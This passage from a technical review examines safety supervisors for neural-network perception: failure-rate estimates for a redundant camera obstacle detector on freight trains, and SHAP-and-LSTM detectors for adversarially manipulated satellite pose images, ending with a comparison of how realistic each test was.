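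Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that a train meets an obstacle or has degraded camera images twice a day. If all misses are independent, the rate of dangerous misses is

$$\frac{2}{24}\times(0.04\times 0.04)^3 \approx 3.4\times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

The rate for three modules is about 300 times lower than the paper's acceptable limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single module would exceed the limit. The paper gives the single-module rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the same formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This discrepancy does not affect the result for three modules.

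The 4% figure is an assumption that Gleirscher and colleagues base on published results for image recognition, in which they found no miss rates below 2%. The 4% figure would also have to hold when a person is more than half a kilometre from the cameras, because a train braking at 1 metre per second squared from 120 km/h needs about 560 metres to stop.

### What happens if the channels share their misses

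The calculation multiplies the miss rate by itself six times, so it depends almost entirely on independence. Shared misses quickly dominate the result, as they did in the earlier example with two channels. The first row below is the published result. The others add misses that affect all six channels at once:

| Assumption | Dangerous misses per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---:|---:|
| All misses independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 330,000 years |
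| One in 33,000 misses shared by all channels | 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| One in ten misses shared by all channels | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| All misses shared | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 12.5 days |

The limit allows no more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses to have a cause that affects all six channels. In the simulated street scenes of Nagao and Machida, two detectors of different designs shared about half of their errors. Six channels would share a smaller fraction than two do, but there is little reason to expect it to be as small as one in 33,000 when they all rely on cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues mention that adding radar or lidar would lower the risk further. These sensors would probably help most by removing shared causes of misses.

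Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to check that the two programs in a module do not make the same mistakes. For each test image, an explanation method marks the pixels that each program needed for its answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two programs' marks are related. If they are, engineers have to retrain or redesign the network.

This test could overstate or understate how related the channels' mistakes are. Two good channels should both mark a fallen tree, so their marks will be related even if their mistakes are not. Channels that normally rely on different pixels may still both miss a person in dark clothes because the image has too little contrast. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct.

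Fog, snow and sandstorms affect all cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one of a module's two channels to detect that its images are unusable, which would trigger an emergency stop. The independence test then covers only the remaining cases. But light mist or low sun may hide a person while leaving most of the image clear. No camera would report a fault, and all six channels could miss the person for the same reason.

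### Searching for overlooked obstacles

Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a network overlooks a whole type of obstacle. The method divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Within a class, one image can be gradually changed into another without changing the network's answer. Testers then pick photographs of obstacles at random from a large collection until they have at least one for every class.

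Finding the number of draws needed to see every class at least once is known as the coupon collector's problem, because people who buy random packets to complete a set of cards face the same question. With 100 equally common classes, it takes 519 draws on average. To search for an unknown type of obstacle, testers assume that it makes up a certain small share of all obstacles and draw enough photographs that at least one example should appear. For a type that accounts for one obstacle in 10,000, about 30,000 photographs give a 95% chance of including it.

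This works only if the collection contains the overlooked type. If nobody has photographed a collapsed crane on a railway track, drawing more photographs from the collection will not reveal that the network misses it. The paper does not apply the procedure to an actual network, so it also leaves open how many classes a network for real railway scenes would have.

If all six channels were independent, the train would miss about four obstacles in a billion. Engineers cannot confirm this rate directly, because showing it with 95% confidence would require testing around 730 million independent obstacles without a single miss, compared with 299 for safe.trAIn's target.

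The calculation also leaves out unnecessary stops. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so their false alarms add up. If each channel processes 10 images per second and independently reports a non-existent obstacle in one image in 10,000, the train brakes unnecessarily about every three minutes. An alarm filter would reduce these stops, but with the drawbacks described earlier.

Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already be certified for low-speed freight trains. However, they acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against the errors of a trained network, so they rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour also rests on the argument that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision, so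 it can't simply be applied to safe.trAIn's regional trains.

### Detecting manipulated images of a satellite

The supervisor in the spacecraft study is designed to detect deliberate manipulation of images. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2025) is by Wang, Aouf and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, and the European Space Agency (ESA). Their network estimates the pose of the satellite Jason-1 as another spacecraft approaches it from 60 to 10 metres. On unaltered computer-generated images, the network's average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation. The researchers then made small changes to the images, calculated to increase this error.

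Their detector uses SHAP values to examine how the network arrives at its answer. These values divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. For example, a network might estimate a distance of 30 metres without information about two features, A and B. It estimates 24 metres with A alone, 28 with B alone and 20 with both. Adding A lowers the estimate by 6 metres if A is added first and by 8 if it is added after B, so A's SHAP value is the average, −7 metres. B's value, calculated the same way, is −3 metres. The two values add up to −10 metres, the difference between the estimates with both features and with neither.

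Calculating such contributions for more than a million pixel values would take too long. Wang and colleagues instead approximate the contributions of 1,000 internal values from a late layer by comparison with 1,000 ordinary images. The pose network has nine outputs, three for position and six for orientation, so each image gives nine lists of 1,000 contributions.

A second network, of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), processes these nine lists in sequence and classifies the image as manipulated or not. LSTMs are often used for speech and other data that arrive in order. According to the paper, the sequence consists of the nine outputs for a single image, so the detector does not use the motion between images. Quadir, in the university's account of the study, instead writes that the network compares successive images over time.

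The researchers set aside a fifth of the 30,000 examples for testing and trained the detector on the rest, roughly 12,000 normal and 12,000 manipulated images. They used five strengths of manipulation on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (severely distorted). Then they tested the detector on complete simulated approaches and on laboratory photographs.

For the photographs, a robot arm moved a camera towards a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1. These images contained real sensor noise, measurement errors and lighting that the training images lacked. Wang and colleagues retrained both networks for this test, but again only on computer-generated images. They also replaced the photographs' background with black and added the manipulation digitally afterwards.

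| Strength of manipulation | Accuracy on simulated approaches | Accuracy on laboratory photographs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% |
| Published average | 99.21% | 96.29% |

The published averages do not match the rows above them, whose simple averages are 99.5% and 97.8%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

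"Accuracy" here is the share of all images that the detector classified correctly, so both missed manipulations and false alarms lower it. At the three highest strengths, the detector made no mistakes on the laboratory photographs, so it raised no false alarms on the normal ones. The normal photographs in the other two tests came from the same set, so the errors in those tests must be almost entirely missed manipulations.

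This makes it possible to estimate the miss rate. In the laboratory test, each normal image had a 20% chance of being followed by a series of ten manipulated ones, so about 71% of the images were manipulated. The overall error at the lowest strength was 9.56%, so the detector missed about 13% of the manipulated images. The same calculation for the simulated approaches, where a series lasted five images, gives about 4%. For the weakest manipulation, the miss rate was therefore roughly three times as high with real photographs as with simulated ones.

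How much these misses matter depends on their effect on the pose. In the simulated approaches, the weakest manipulation never prevented the spacecraft from reaching its target position. The detector was less reliable on the laboratory photographs, where detection mattered more because weak manipulation disturbed the position estimate more than in the simulation.

### From digital to physical manipulation

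A summary of the same project, ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), also describes a more demanding test. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.) The researchers projected the manipulation onto the satellite model itself and photographed the result. The detection rate fell to 80%. ESA lists lighting and the camera's image processing among the possible reasons.

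The summary doesn't give the number of images or the false-alarm rate for this test. If 71% of the images were again manipulated and the 80% figure refers to accuracy, a detector that raised an alarm on every image would have scored almost as well. Performance clearly dropped considerably, but the result is otherwise hard to interpret.

The project also tested detectors for a network that steers a simulated Mars lander by camera. When the manipulation lasted until touchdown, the LSTM detector was right 96.1% of the time. In a second test, the manipulation stopped after 30 steps, but by then it had pushed the lander into situations that did not occur in training. The detector had to distinguish manipulated images from merely unfamiliar ones, and its accuracy fell to 90.2%. The accuracy of a detector based on a transformer, a newer type of network for sequences, fell from 97.9% to 92.9%. These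 tests used no real images.

All these detectors were trained and tested on a single method of manipulation, so the results do not show how well they would recognise another method or an attacker who knows about the detector. ESA also notes that the project did not thoroughly examine what a spacecraft should do after an alarm.

### How realistic the tests were

The most realistic test vehicle, the Volkswagen, produced no detection rate, and the most impressive figure, for the freight train, comes from no test at all. The other tests at least measured the same supervisor, or the same type of supervisor, under two or more conditions:

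| Test | Setting | What changed | Result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and Anomaly Monitors (Aslam and colleagues) | Real car, staged scenes in a car park | Retraining on the recorded scene | Alarm, then no alarm; no rates |
| SMIRK (Borg and colleagues) | Simulator only | Different human figures and shapes | Correct detections rejected: 0.02%, then 1.8% |
| Freight train (Gleirscher and colleagues) | Calculation only | Nothing | No measurements |
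| Satellite pose (Wang and colleagues) | Simulation and laboratory model | Photographs instead of computer-generated images | Accuracy: 99.2%, then 96.3% |
| Satellite pose (ESA) | Laboratory model | Projected instead of digital manipulation | Detection: 80% after the change |
| Mars lander (ESA) | Simulator only | Unfamiliar situations after the manipulation | LSTM accuracy: 96.1%, then 90.2% |

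In every case with comparable figures, performance fell when conditions changed. The satellite detector handled the change best. It was trained without any photographs but still classified most of them correctly. However, its task was fairly narrow, with one known satellite, a black background and one method of manipulation.

SMIRK's results changed most. The share of pedestrians it wrongly rejected rose about ninetyfold when the test used new figures in different clothes, although the simulator, camera, road and weather stayed the same. Neither car study varied the weather, and the train study used no images. On a real road, clothing, weather, light and background would all change together.
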